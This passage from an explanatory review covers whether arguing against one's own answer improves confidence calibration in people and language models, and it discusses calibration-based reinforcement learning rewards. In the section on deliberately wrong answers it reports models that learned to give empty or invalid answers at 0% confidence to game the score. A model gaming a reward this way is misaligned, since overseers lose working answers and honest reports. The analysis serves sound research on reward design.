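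Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite two negative results besides the one with lawyers. In a 1996 study by Allwood and Granhag, arguments against the chosen answer didn't affect calibration. In a 2000 study, Newby-Clark and others had people imagine pessimistic scenarios for their own plans, but their predictions stayed too optimistic.

### Trick questions and random error

All of this assumes that overconfidence comes from a fault in how people think. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that general-knowledge quizzes provide little or no evidence of such a fault. They thought the choice of questions and random error could explain most of the overconfidence psychologists had observed.

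People often answer quiz questions with rules of thumb. For instance, when asked which of two cities is larger, they might pick the one they have heard of. This usually works, and their confidence roughly reflects how often it works. But people who write quizzes like surprising facts, so they choose too many questions on which the rule gives the wrong answer. This makes quiz takers look overconfident, even though the same confidence would be about right for ordinary questions.

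To test this, Juslin and colleagues gathered results from 130 sets of two-choice questions. For 35 sets, researchers had defined a population, such as all the countries in the world, and drawn from it at random. The other 95 were ordinary quizzes.

| Questions | Average confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the researchers (95 sets) | 73% | 64% | 9 points |
| Drawn at random (35 sets) | 73% | 72% | 1 point |

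Griffin and Tversky had objected that random questions tend to be easier, and that people are less overconfident on easy questions. So Juslin and colleagues compared only harder sets of chosen and random questions, matched so that people got 65% right on each. Overconfidence was 10 points on the chosen questions and 5 on the random ones. This suggests that the way questions are chosen explains some of the overconfidence, but not all of it.

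Random error can also produce overconfidence. Suppose someone has an accurate sense of how likely each answer is to be right, but makes small random errors when turning it into a number between 50% and 100%. Some of the answers they mark 100% will have only a 90% chance of being right. None will be answers they rated too low, because the scale stops at 100%, so the answers they call certain will sometimes be wrong. At the other end, some of the answers they mark 50% will have a 60% chance of being right, so more than half will be right. Psychologists routinely see both patterns.

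Bad luck on a quiz can also make people look overconfident. Suppose two people are both 75% confident and would both get 75% right in the long run. If one happens to score 80% and the other 70%, the first looks underconfident by five points and the second overconfident by five. Across many people or quizzes, this makes low scores and apparent overconfidence go together even when nobody has misjudged anything. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's random sets for this and for the ends of the scale, the relationship between difficulty and overconfidence shrank by about two thirds, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

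They also argued against one-sided thinking as the explanation for overconfidence. People tend to be underconfident when they get more than about 75% of the answers right. If people are overconfident on hard questions because they search memory for evidence that supports their answer, they would have to search for evidence against their answer on easier questions, which seems unlikely.

If this objection and the hint objection are both right, counterarguments have nothing to correct, because the quiz makes people look overconfident and the request for objections makes them write smaller numbers. But that doesn't explain why Koriat and colleagues' volunteers improved after writing contradicting reasons and not after writing supporting ones. All the groups answered the same kind of question, so a poor choice of questions can't account for the difference. Sieck and colleagues add that random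 error can account for changes like this only if we assume after the fact that the instruction changed the amount of error.

Learning that the questions were to blame wouldn't help an overseer much either. In Juslin and colleagues' data, average confidence was 73% for both kinds of question, although people got 8 percentage points fewer right on the chosen ones. An overseer would want to know that the chosen questions were trickier, but people gave no sign of noticing.

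### Neglecting the other answer

Sieck and colleagues did think people's reasoning was at fault, but in a slightly different way than Koriat and colleagues had proposed. On their account, when people are asked, for example, whether Shakespeare was born in Stratford-on-Avon or London, one option immediately feels more familiar. They assume for the moment that it is true, search their memory with it in mind, and explain to themselves why it would be true. Their confidence depends on how good that explanation seems and how easily the facts came to mind. Unless something goes wrong, they hardly think about the other option. Sieck and colleagues call this "option fixation".

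If they are right, people should become less overconfident when they judge each option separately. In their first experiment, 184 students answered 30 questions about personal finance. Some rated their confidence in the usual way. Others saw each option alone and gave the probability that it was true. Their ratings for the two options didn't have to add up to 100%, so the researchers divided the rating for the chosen option by the sum of both. For example, a student who gave 90% to the chosen option and 30% to the other would have a confidence of 90 ÷ 120, or 75%.

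Rating the options separately reduced confidence and overconfidence, and made confidence depend more on how tempting the wrong option was. For some questions, the researchers used the wrong answers that had attracted the most high school students in an earlier survey, and for others they used less popular ones. Among students who chose an answer first, a less tempting wrong option raised confidence by 0.15 standard deviations with the usual method and by 0.67 when they rated the options separately. A student who was just taking a hint would have no reason to lower their confidence more when the wrong option was plausible. This is better evidence for a differential shift than anything in the studies that asked people to list reasons.

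A second experiment with 141 students added a group who had to explain in writing why each option was true before rating it. They were the least overconfident, and on some questions they were underconfident. A less tempting wrong option raised their confidence by 0.40 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for students who rated the options separately without explaining them and 0.03 for those who used the usual method. The theory predicts this order, but this time the differences in sensitivity between the groups weren't statistically significant.

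The students didn't combine the ratings themselves, so they may not have become better judges of their own answers. Sieck and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further training to teach people to combine ratings unaided. An overseer who only wants a useful number could do the division instead. The overseer could do the same with a language model's ratings of several options, which often add up to far more than 100%.

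This account also changes which counterarguments are useful. Sieck and colleagues suspect that asking people for reasons for and against each option interferes with their memory, because they don't store what they know in that form. It may be better to ask them why the other answer would be true than what is wrong with the one they chose.

### Listing unknowns

Both requests have people use evidence they already have. Walters and colleagues thought that people are also overconfident because they overlook evidence they don't have. Suppose someone has to say which of four cars has the largest engine and picks the Nissan Altima. They may then realize that one of the other options is a Mazda CX-5, and they don't know what that is. This doesn't favor any answer, but it should make them less sure of their own.

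In their first study, 134 students listed the reasons for their confidence and rated how much each reason concerned something unknown. Students who thought more about unknowns were less overconfident. How strongly their reasons favored the chosen answer over its rival didn't predict overconfidence, which casts some doubt on the idea that one-sided evidence causes overconfidence. But the study couldn't show what caused what, since people who already feel unsure may be more likely to mention what they don't know.

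Walters and colleagues then compared the two instructions directly. In one experiment, 254 people answered eight four-option questions. Some wrote two reasons for an answer they had rejected, some named two pieces of missing information that would help them decide, and the rest did neither. In another, 250 people answered ten two-option questions without either instruction, then ten more with one of the two instructions.

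| | Confidence | Right answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four options** | | | |
| No instruction | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for another answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| **Two options** | | | |
| Before and after reasons for another answer | 68.0% to 66.0% | 63.5% to 62.6% | 4.5 to 3.4 points |
| Before and after unknowns | 67.8% to 62.8% | 62.3% to 62.0% | 5.5 to 0.8 points |

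When people had four options, arguing for another answer didn't change their confidence, and they got more answers right, which is the opposite of what the hint objection predicts. With two options, confidence fell by two points and accuracy didn't improve. The fall in overconfidence wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence significantly in both, but the difference between the two instructions was too small to be sure of.

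The researchers drew the questions in the second experiment at random, which partly answers Juslin and colleagues' complaint about trick questions. People were still overconfident by about five points before receiving either instruction, much as they were on the harder random sets in Juslin and colleagues' review.

Random questions also let Walters and colleagues check whether the instructions lowered confidence that was already accurate. People were overconfident about four topics, including the calories in food and the atomic weights of elements. They were well calibrated or underconfident about five others, such as life expectancy and the populations of US states. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points in the first group of topics. In the second group, average underconfidence went from 2.6 to 3.9 points, which wasn't a significant change. Arguing for another answer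 didn't significantly reduce overconfidence in the first group or significantly change confidence in the second.

If listing unknowns lowers confidence only where it is too high, that counts strongly against the hint objection. The instruction told people that the important thing was to write down two things they didn't know. That is as broad a hint as any request for counterarguments, and a hint should lower confidence on every subject. But the evidence that the effect is selective just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.063). It also concerns whole subjects, and someone could become less sure of all their answers about calories without knowing any better which were wrong.

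Walters and colleagues also point out that people can list only the gaps in their knowledge that they can recognize. An intelligence analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons may realize, when asked what information is missing, that nobody knows whether the country has enriched uranium. An analyst who doesn't know that such weapons need enriched uranium won't think of that question, however often they are asked.

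## The case that arguing can raise confidence

Coming up with counterarguments might also make people more confident. Suppose a manager asks for ten reasons why a plan could fail. The first three come quickly, the next four are harder to find, and then nothing more comes to mind. Sanna and colleagues thought that people take this difficulty as a sign that few such reasons exist and that the plan is probably sound. People who took the exercise seriously would then end up more confident than people who made a token effort.

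The idea comes from *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1991), an experiment that asked people to recall either six or twelve times they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence that they were assertive, but rated themselves as less assertive. The researchers proposed that people found twelve examples hard to recall and took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. When people could blame the difficulty on background music, those who recalled twelve rated themselves as more assertive than those who recalled six.

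It can be reasonable to become more confident in an answer after searching for strong objections and finding none. In an invented example, 60 of 100 answers are right, and a careful search turns up a strong objection to 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The search finds strong objections to 28 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so an answer with a strong objection has a 30% chance of being right. It finds none for 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so those answers have an 80% chance. Someone who began 60% confident in an answer should therefore become more confident if the search finds no strong objection and less confident if it finds one.

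Hardly anyone can think of ten good objections to an answer, whether it is right or wrong, so running out after seven is no evidence that it is right. According to Sanna and colleagues, people overlook this and treat the difficulty as a fact about the answer, when it comes from the number of objections the experimenter asked for.

### Ten ways to lose a war

Sanna and colleagues tested this on hindsight bias. The usual remedy for that bias is to think about how things could have turned out differently. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had. They then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won, and estimated a probability. Control groups estimated a probability without learning the outcome or listing anything.

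In the first experiment, 56 students estimated how likely the losing side had been to win. In the second, 79 students estimated what chance they would have given the actual winner if they hadn't known the result. The second experiment also had a group who learned the outcome but listed nothing. The table gives average estimates, with the number of students in brackets.

| | Outcome unknown | Outcome known, no list | Two thoughts | Ten thoughts |
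|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: chance for the losing side | 55% (20) | – | 45% (17) | 24% (19) |
| Second experiment: chance for the winning side | 48% (19) | 58% (20) | 54% (19) | 68% (21) |

(In the control groups, who didn't know of a winner or loser, about half the students rated the British and half the Gurkhas.)

The second experiment matters more because it compares listing ten thoughts with listing none. Knowing the outcome raised the estimate from 48% to 58%, which is ordinary hindsight bias. Trying to list ten ways it could have gone differently raised it by another ten points, and both increases were statistically significant. Listing two thoughts lowered it by four points, but that difference was not significant. Sanna and colleagues therefore had better evidence that a long list increases hindsight bias than that a short one reduces it.

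Students in the second experiment also rated how difficult it was to list their thoughts, from 1 to 7. The median rating was 3 for those who listed two thoughts and 6 for those who listed ten. Students who found the task harder tended to give the winner a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.78. This is weaker support for the mechanism than it looks, because the calculation combined the two groups. The ten-thought group gave higher difficulty ratings and higher probabilities, which would produce a correlation even if difficulty had no effect on anyone's estimate.

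The students who had to list ten thoughts also fell short, averaging 6.7 in the first experiment and 8.8 in the second. The empty lines alone could have led them to conclude that alternatives were scarce, regardless of how hard the task felt.

A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), is better evidence that it matters how people interpret the difficulty. Participants listed four or twelve ways that a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing twelve increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend went the other way. If that result is sound, the same difficulty can raise or lower confidence depending on how people explain it.

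### Later tests of the difficulty effect

Psychologists published many studies of the effect before they began checking it on larger samples. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 582 results from 263 studies in which people listed either a few or many examples before making a judgment. In studies that followed the standard design, the average effect was medium-sized, and how difficult the listing felt accounted for a third to a half of it.

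That leaves room for other explanations. For instance, people who have to produce many examples may also think of more conflicting ones. Someone looking for a tenth objection might notice reasons why the first nine are wrong, which could raise their confidence even if they infer nothing from how hard the search is.

Weingarten and Hutchinson also found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish successful studies but not failed ones, and estimated that it could account for up to a third of the effect. More worryingly, they report in a footnote that when they gave large studies more weight, the average correlation in the standard design was 0.14, but it rose to 0.24 if they left out some unpublished samples that were far larger than the rest.

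Two of the researchers behind those samples also worked on a later national study, *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics* (Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues, 2019). It tested seven well-known findings on randomly sampled, representative groups of American adults. Six held up, though they were weaker than in studies of college students, but ease of retrieval did not.

Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) tested confidence more directly in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*. In their first study, 343 people identified someone they had seen and gave either a few or many reasons for their choice. In two more, with 350 and 312 people, participants listed different numbers of examples of a strong or weak memory. The number of reasons or examples did not affect people's confidence in their identification. The researchers then repeated the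 1991 assertiveness experiment with 661 people and again found no effect.

In three of these four studies, people with the longer list found the task harder, as the theory predicts, but the difficulty didn't change their judgment. So the unreliable step seems to be the inference from "this is hard" to "there can't be many".

The original evidence was thin too, according to *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a Replication Index blog post that reanalyzed the data behind the 2018 review. The first of the three 1991 experiments had 36 participants and a borderline result. The reanalysis found that seven samples of fewer than ten people each had strongly influenced the 2018 correction for publication bias. When studies were weighted by size, the corrected effect was practically zero. A new analysis of 128 published tests led to the same conclusion. Of those tests,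 83% were statistically significant, but the spread of their results suggested that only about 8% of all the tests researchers ran were significant.

Another reason for caution about the hindsight experiments is that journals have retracted eight papers by their lead author, as Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports. Replication Index writes that one of them, on ease of retrieval, came under suspicion of fraud, and its *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021) adds that the 2018 review included seven of his studies. This doesn't prove anything about the war experiments, and the backfire could still be real in hindsight tasks, which neither of the large replications used. But the evidence for it comes from about 20 students per group, and the mechanism behind it has failed in much larger samples, so it would be unwise to design a prompt around it.

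### When the alternatives look weak

There is much stronger evidence that considering alternatives can also raise confidence when people give belief distributions, in which they divide 100% among all the possible outcomes. Someone predicting a football team's score might put 10% on 13 to 18 points, 60% on 19 to 24 and 30% on 25 to 30. Filling in every range forces people to consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore, which ought to make them less sure of their best guess.

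Earlier research seemed to confirm this. The 90% ranges that researchers calculated from people's distributions were wider than the ranges other people gave when asked for one directly. But Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that people were putting a few percent on outcomes they considered impossible, just because the form had a slider for them. They later found that over 60% of participants gave some probability to ranges they had not ticked as possible a moment earlier.

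Everyone therefore reported their confidence in the same way. People made a prediction, some filled in a distribution, and then all gave the chance that their prediction was close. The predictions were about sports results or other people's preferences, such as the share of respondents who prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas. People were overconfident to begin with. In one study, football fans gave themselves a 60.5% chance of coming within five points of a team's score, but 37.7% of their predictions did.

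Hu and Simmons expected the distributions to help. Nine of their ten studies had a comparison group that only made predictions. In eight of those, people who filled in a distribution rated their chance of being right 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points higher than the comparison group did, and the difference was statistically significant in five. In the ninth, their estimates were about a point lower, which could easily be chance. It made no difference whether people filled in the distribution before or after predicting.

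These effects are small, but the studies were large (most had more than a thousand people) and preregistered. The correlation between people's confidence and their accuracy was about the same with and without the distribution, so the extra confidence was close to a uniform shift in the wrong direction and didn't help anyone pick out bad predictions.

Other ways of bringing alternatives to mind did little better. Asking people for second-best and third-best guesses raised confidence in their first guess by about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale in both studies of this method. Asking people how surprised they would be by each range of outcomes made no clear difference. Ticking every range that might contain the answer lowered confidence by 0.23 points in one study, but not in two later ones. When people ticked the ranges and then assigned probabilities to them, their confidence went up again.

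So seeing the alternatives seems harmless, but assigning probabilities to them raises confidence. Hu and Simmons found that most people gave more than half of their probability to the three ranges nearest their own prediction, so the numbers they had assigned seemed to support it. In two exploratory studies, people whose confidence had risen mostly said that the exercise had shown them how likely their prediction was or how implausible the others were. Many of those whose confidence had fallen said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't thought of.

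This fits Hirt and Markman's finding that considering an alternative works better when the alternative is plausible. Plausibility may also explain why the results differ from those of Sieck and colleagues, whose students became less overconfident after rating two answers separately. The second answer was often tempting, while a form covering every possible score lists mostly outcomes nobody believes in.

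Unlike Koriat and colleagues' volunteers, though, the people in Hu and Simmons' studies didn't have to write down reasons. Having to explain why an unlikely outcome might happen could make it seem more likely. But someone who can think only of weak reasons may be in much the same position as someone looking at a row of ranges marked 1%.

### Models that both expect to win

Language models can also become more confident while reading arguments against their position. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy questions in pairs. Each debater wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal that had to quote and answer the opponent's claims, and a closing speech. After each speech, it privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though newer models have since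 surpassed both.

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' confidence in winning should average 50%. A debater might have a good reason to be more confident in a particular debate, since it has just written a speech its opponent hasn't answered, but this can't justify an average above 50% across all debaters. Average confidence was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning.

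Prasad and Nguyen then had models debate copies of themselves and tried several changes to the instructions.

| Debate | After opening | After closing | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 10.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 11.1 |
| Copies, with confidence visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% | 10.7 |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 7.1 |
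| Prompt to consider both winning and losing | 67.0% | 70.1% | 3.1 |

The fourth row is the hardest to excuse, because these models had the right answer, started from it on average, and still drifted away from it as they argued. Prasad and Nguyen had trouble establishing who won each debate, because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves, but the comparison with 50% holds whoever won.

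However, the debaters had to defend a side and wrote a reply to each objection they met, so the debates were not a test of counterarguments. People who explain why something might happen come to think it more likely, as Hirt and Markman's students did, and the models may have been doing something similar. The debates do suggest that an objection needn't lower a model's confidence if the model then rebuts it.

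The prompt in the last row comes closer to "consider the opposite", because it told the models to think through why they would win and also why their opponent could. This cut the rise to about three points, the smallest of any version. But the models were already 67% confident after their opening speeches, and they finished 20 points too high. The prompt also asked for reasons on both sides, a kind of request that barely helped Koriat and colleagues' volunteers. Prasad and Nguyen didn't report a version that asked only for reasons the model might lose.

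Some of the improvement might come from the hint in the request. In another version, the researchers told models that their opponent was a highly skilled debater, when it was a copy of the same model. Confidence then rose by 6.7 points instead of 11.1, although nobody had asked the models to consider opposing arguments.

### Asking for several estimates

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested a method similar to the belief distributions on newer models. It compared asking a model for one number with asking for five, each with a weight for how likely the model thought that number was. A program then took the weighted average. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for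 five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

The first stage covered six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and several biases familiar from research on people. Jhang registered 45 tests in advance, some of the biases themselves and others of the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven showed a reliable difference, but only one, a harmful effect, was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set for a difference that mattered. In that test, the open model gpt-oss-120b read what had happened in an everyday situation and then estimated how likely that outcome was. Its answers were about ten points further from 100% when it gave five estimates. Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved about four points in the other direction.

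That result is harmful in the opposite direction from a backfire, because gpt-oss-120b became less sure of something it had just learned was true. There was also little hindsight bias for the exercise to correct or worsen. When models learned an outcome and had to set it aside, they overcorrected in four of the six set-ups, giving it a slightly lower probability than they had before learning it.

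In a later experiment, Jhang gave four models problems with exact answers. Some required updating a probability on new evidence, such as the result of an imperfect test. Others asked for the combined success rate of two groups, with each group described by either how many succeeded or how many failed. The table gives the average distance from the correct answer in percentage points, and the average gap between answers to the two descriptions.

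| Request | Error in updating | Error in combined rate | Gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Step-by-step calculation | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for several weighted estimates doubled the error on one kind of problem and cut it by about three quarters on the other. On both, the error was higher than when the models gave several estimates without weights. When Jhang averaged the weighted answers without using the weights, the errors changed by less than a tenth of a point. The increase therefore came from the models giving different estimates when asked to weight them, and not from the arithmetic of weighting.

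Jhang tested two changes properly on four models: committing to one estimate first, and then listing five more in ascending order. Neither reduced errors on average, although the two together had helped GPT-4o mini in an early trial on four updating problems. On both kinds of problem, the models did best when they simply worked out the answer, but an overseer can't use that method for questions that have no formula.

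The table doesn't separate estimates that were too high from those that were too low, so it can't show whether the models became overconfident. But it suggests that making a model consider more possibilities can make its estimates worse, not just waste time. The effect depended on the model and the task, and an overseer wouldn't know in advance whether it would help or hurt.

### Backfire without effort

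Of these human mechanisms, felt difficulty is the least likely to work in a language model. A model does roughly the same amount of computation per token for its tenth objection as for its first, and there is no good evidence that it feels effort as people do. If asked for ten objections, it will normally write ten. Even people mostly seem to ignore the feeling in large studies, so there isn't much of an effect to carry over.

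The idea is more plausible if it doesn't depend on feelings. The students who ran out of thoughts could see that their lists were short. A model's list can similarly affect its confidence, because the model generates each word from the text so far, including what it has already written. If the last six of ten objections are repetitive or far-fetched, the list resembles one written about an answer with few flaws, and a high confidence rating would be a natural way to continue. As with the students, some of that weakness would come from the request for ten objections, and the model might not adjust its rating for this.

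Hu and Simmons' explanation transfers most easily to models, since it requires only that weak alternatives make the favorite look strong by comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models put more trust in answers that appear to be their own, which gives some reason to expect this effect. A model that raises an objection and then explains why it fails has added text supporting its answer, and that text appears to be its own. The debating models did this for two rounds, and their confidence rose in both.

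Neither Prasad and Nguyen nor Jhang varied the number of objections a model had to write or whether it could answer them. Varying either would be a direct test. If weak objections raise confidence, a model should be more confident after writing ten than after writing two. The rise should be largest for right answers, because good objections to those are hardest to find. In that case, the unintended rise would help an overseer tell right answers from wrong ones, although the model's average confidence would be further from its actual accuracy.

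## The case for rewarding calibrated answers directly

Generating counterarguments may be an indirect way to improve confidence estimates. Koriat and colleagues tried to change how people think, hoping that their estimates would improve as a result. The alternative is to score the estimates themselves and let people, or models, work out how to improve their scores. They can learn to argue against their own answers if that helps.

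### Scoring people

Feedback on calibration can work quickly, though people may learn only to state lower probabilities. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran an 11-session experiment and then a three-session one. In both, nearly all the learning came after the first round of feedback.

Feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence, though. Sieck and Arkes (2005) had people judge from five clues whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide. In two experiments, people stayed overconfident after feedback on the right answers and on their own calibration. Only a stronger form of calibration feedback, tested in a third experiment, reduced overconfidence.

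The largest test came from a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. The volunteers answered questions about world events, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. The training taught them to think in probabilities, warned them about overconfidence, and included a short quiz with feedback on their accuracy.

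| | Confidence | Right forecasts | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted all year. The difference between trained and untrained teams wasn't statistically significant. Most of the effect came from lower confidence, which a warning about overconfidence would also produce. Team members, whom the researchers encouraged to challenge each other's reasoning, were more accurate and slightly more confident than people working alone. They also shared information, so the arguing may not have helped.

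All four groups received Brier scores and saw their rank on a leaderboard, and all were well calibrated by the standards of laboratory studies. This fits the idea that scoring improves calibration, but Moore and colleagues had no unscored group, so they couldn't tell how much the scores contributed. Volunteers with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Forecasts that people called certain still came true only 84% of the time.

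### Why ordinary training encourages bold guesses

Developers can score a language model far more often than anyone could score a person. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempts that get high rewards more likely. When a program can check the answers, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

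Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this encourages guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1 if it guesses and zero if it admits that it doesn't know. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above zero. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so the model loses nothing by claiming to be certain.

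Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on multi-step questions. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but nearly all its confidence scores ended up between 90% and 100%. Its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of its confident answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.50, so using its confidence to choose which answers to check was no better than picking at random.

For the many requests whose answers a program can't check, developers often use a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score responses. Reward models can themselves be biased against doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared how five of them scored plain answers and the same answers prefaced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a reward model would score a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong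 answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest. All five significantly favored plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

A model that lists objections to its own answer sounds less sure of it, so these reward models might well give the answer a lower score. Training on those scores would discourage the model from listing objections, which is what an overseer wants it to do. But Fein and colleagues tested only one short phrase, and a reward model could score a paragraph of specific objections differently.

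The bias seems fairly easy to reduce. The researchers found the pattern in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. Afterward, the reward models tended to favor hedged answers on questions they got wrong themselves and plain answers on questions they got right. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected scores.

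### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer. The reward is correctness minus squared error, where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², or 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

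p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Its expected reward is then *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%. For an answer with an 80% chance, the expected reward is 0.64 if the model states 80%.

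Wu and colleagues derive the same reward by considering an overseer who accepts any answer whose confidence is at least some cutoff *t*. The model gets 1 for an accepted right answer, −1 for an accepted wrong answer, and 2*t* − 1 for a rejected answer. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, acceptance gives an average reward of 2*p* − 1, which is higher than the reward for rejection only when *p* is above *t*.

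If the model doesn't know the cutoff *t*, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its average rewards are the same as RLCR's. A right answer with confidence *q* earns 1 for each cutoff below *q* and 2*t* − 1 for each cutoff above it, which averages *q* + (*q* − *q*²), or 2*q* − *q*². A wrong answer earns −1 instead of 1 for each cutoff below *q*, so it averages −*q* + (*q* − *q*²), or −*q*².

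Wu and colleagues had first tried telling the model the cutoff and letting it decide whether to answer, but its refusals hardly depended on the cutoff, and it declined to answer some questions even when mistakes carried no penalty. Having the model state a probability, and applying the cutoff afterwards, worked much better.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

Not every proper scoring rule is safe to add to a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalty has no limit. It adds ln *q* to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so a model that states its true probability expects

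p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

With a 20% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.20 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. The model could instead give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0% confidence. Its correctness reward would be 0 and its logarithmic penalty would be ln 1, which is also 0. This scores better than trying to answer correctly whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. A larger reward for right answers would lower that threshold but never remove it, because the logarithmic penalty always outweighs the reward when the chance of being right is small enough.

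Under RLCR, a deliberate mistake also earns 0, but an honest attempt earns p², which is more if there is any chance of success. This protection depends on the correctness term. With squared error alone, an honest attempt earns −p(1 − p), so a deliberate mistake is better unless the model is certain. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on squared error alone, it learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect ECE of zero but also an accuracy of zero.

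In one test of the logarithmic score, the model played a guessing game in which it predicted which of five outcomes would come next from at most five earlier draws. It soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. A model trained with squared error and the correctness term got 34.4% right. On the multi-step questions, however, the logarithmic score caused no collapse. Accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% with RLCR, and ECE was 0.07, against 0.03.

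### Results on familiar tasks

The table compares the ordinary right-or-wrong reward with the calibrated one, on the kinds of task used in training. The first two rows are Damani and colleagues' results and the last two are Wu and colleagues', who trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on mathematics. (Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE.)

| Test, ordinary → calibrated reward | Right answers | AUROC | ECE |
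|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.47 → 0.67 | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| AIME 2024 competition problems | 70.5% → 75.5% | 0.88 → 0.96 | 0.22 → 0.03 |
| BeyondAIME, 100 harder problems | 36.1% → 39.5% | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.56 → 0.18 |

Calibration improved a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy. Discrimination also improved, so the change was more than a uniform shift in confidence. On BeyondAIME, the 4-billion-parameter model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5, a much larger 2025 OpenAI model that solved 68% of the problems and had an AUROC of 0.71. The comparison may favor the small model, because its errors could be easier to spot if it finds some problems easy and others hopeless.

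In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors they classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to flag doubt in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without a flag and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer lost 2 points without a flag and earned 0 with one. Under these rewards, flagging gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a flag rose from 38% to 59%. Unlike a single number at the end, a flag shows an overseer where the reasoning became doubtful.

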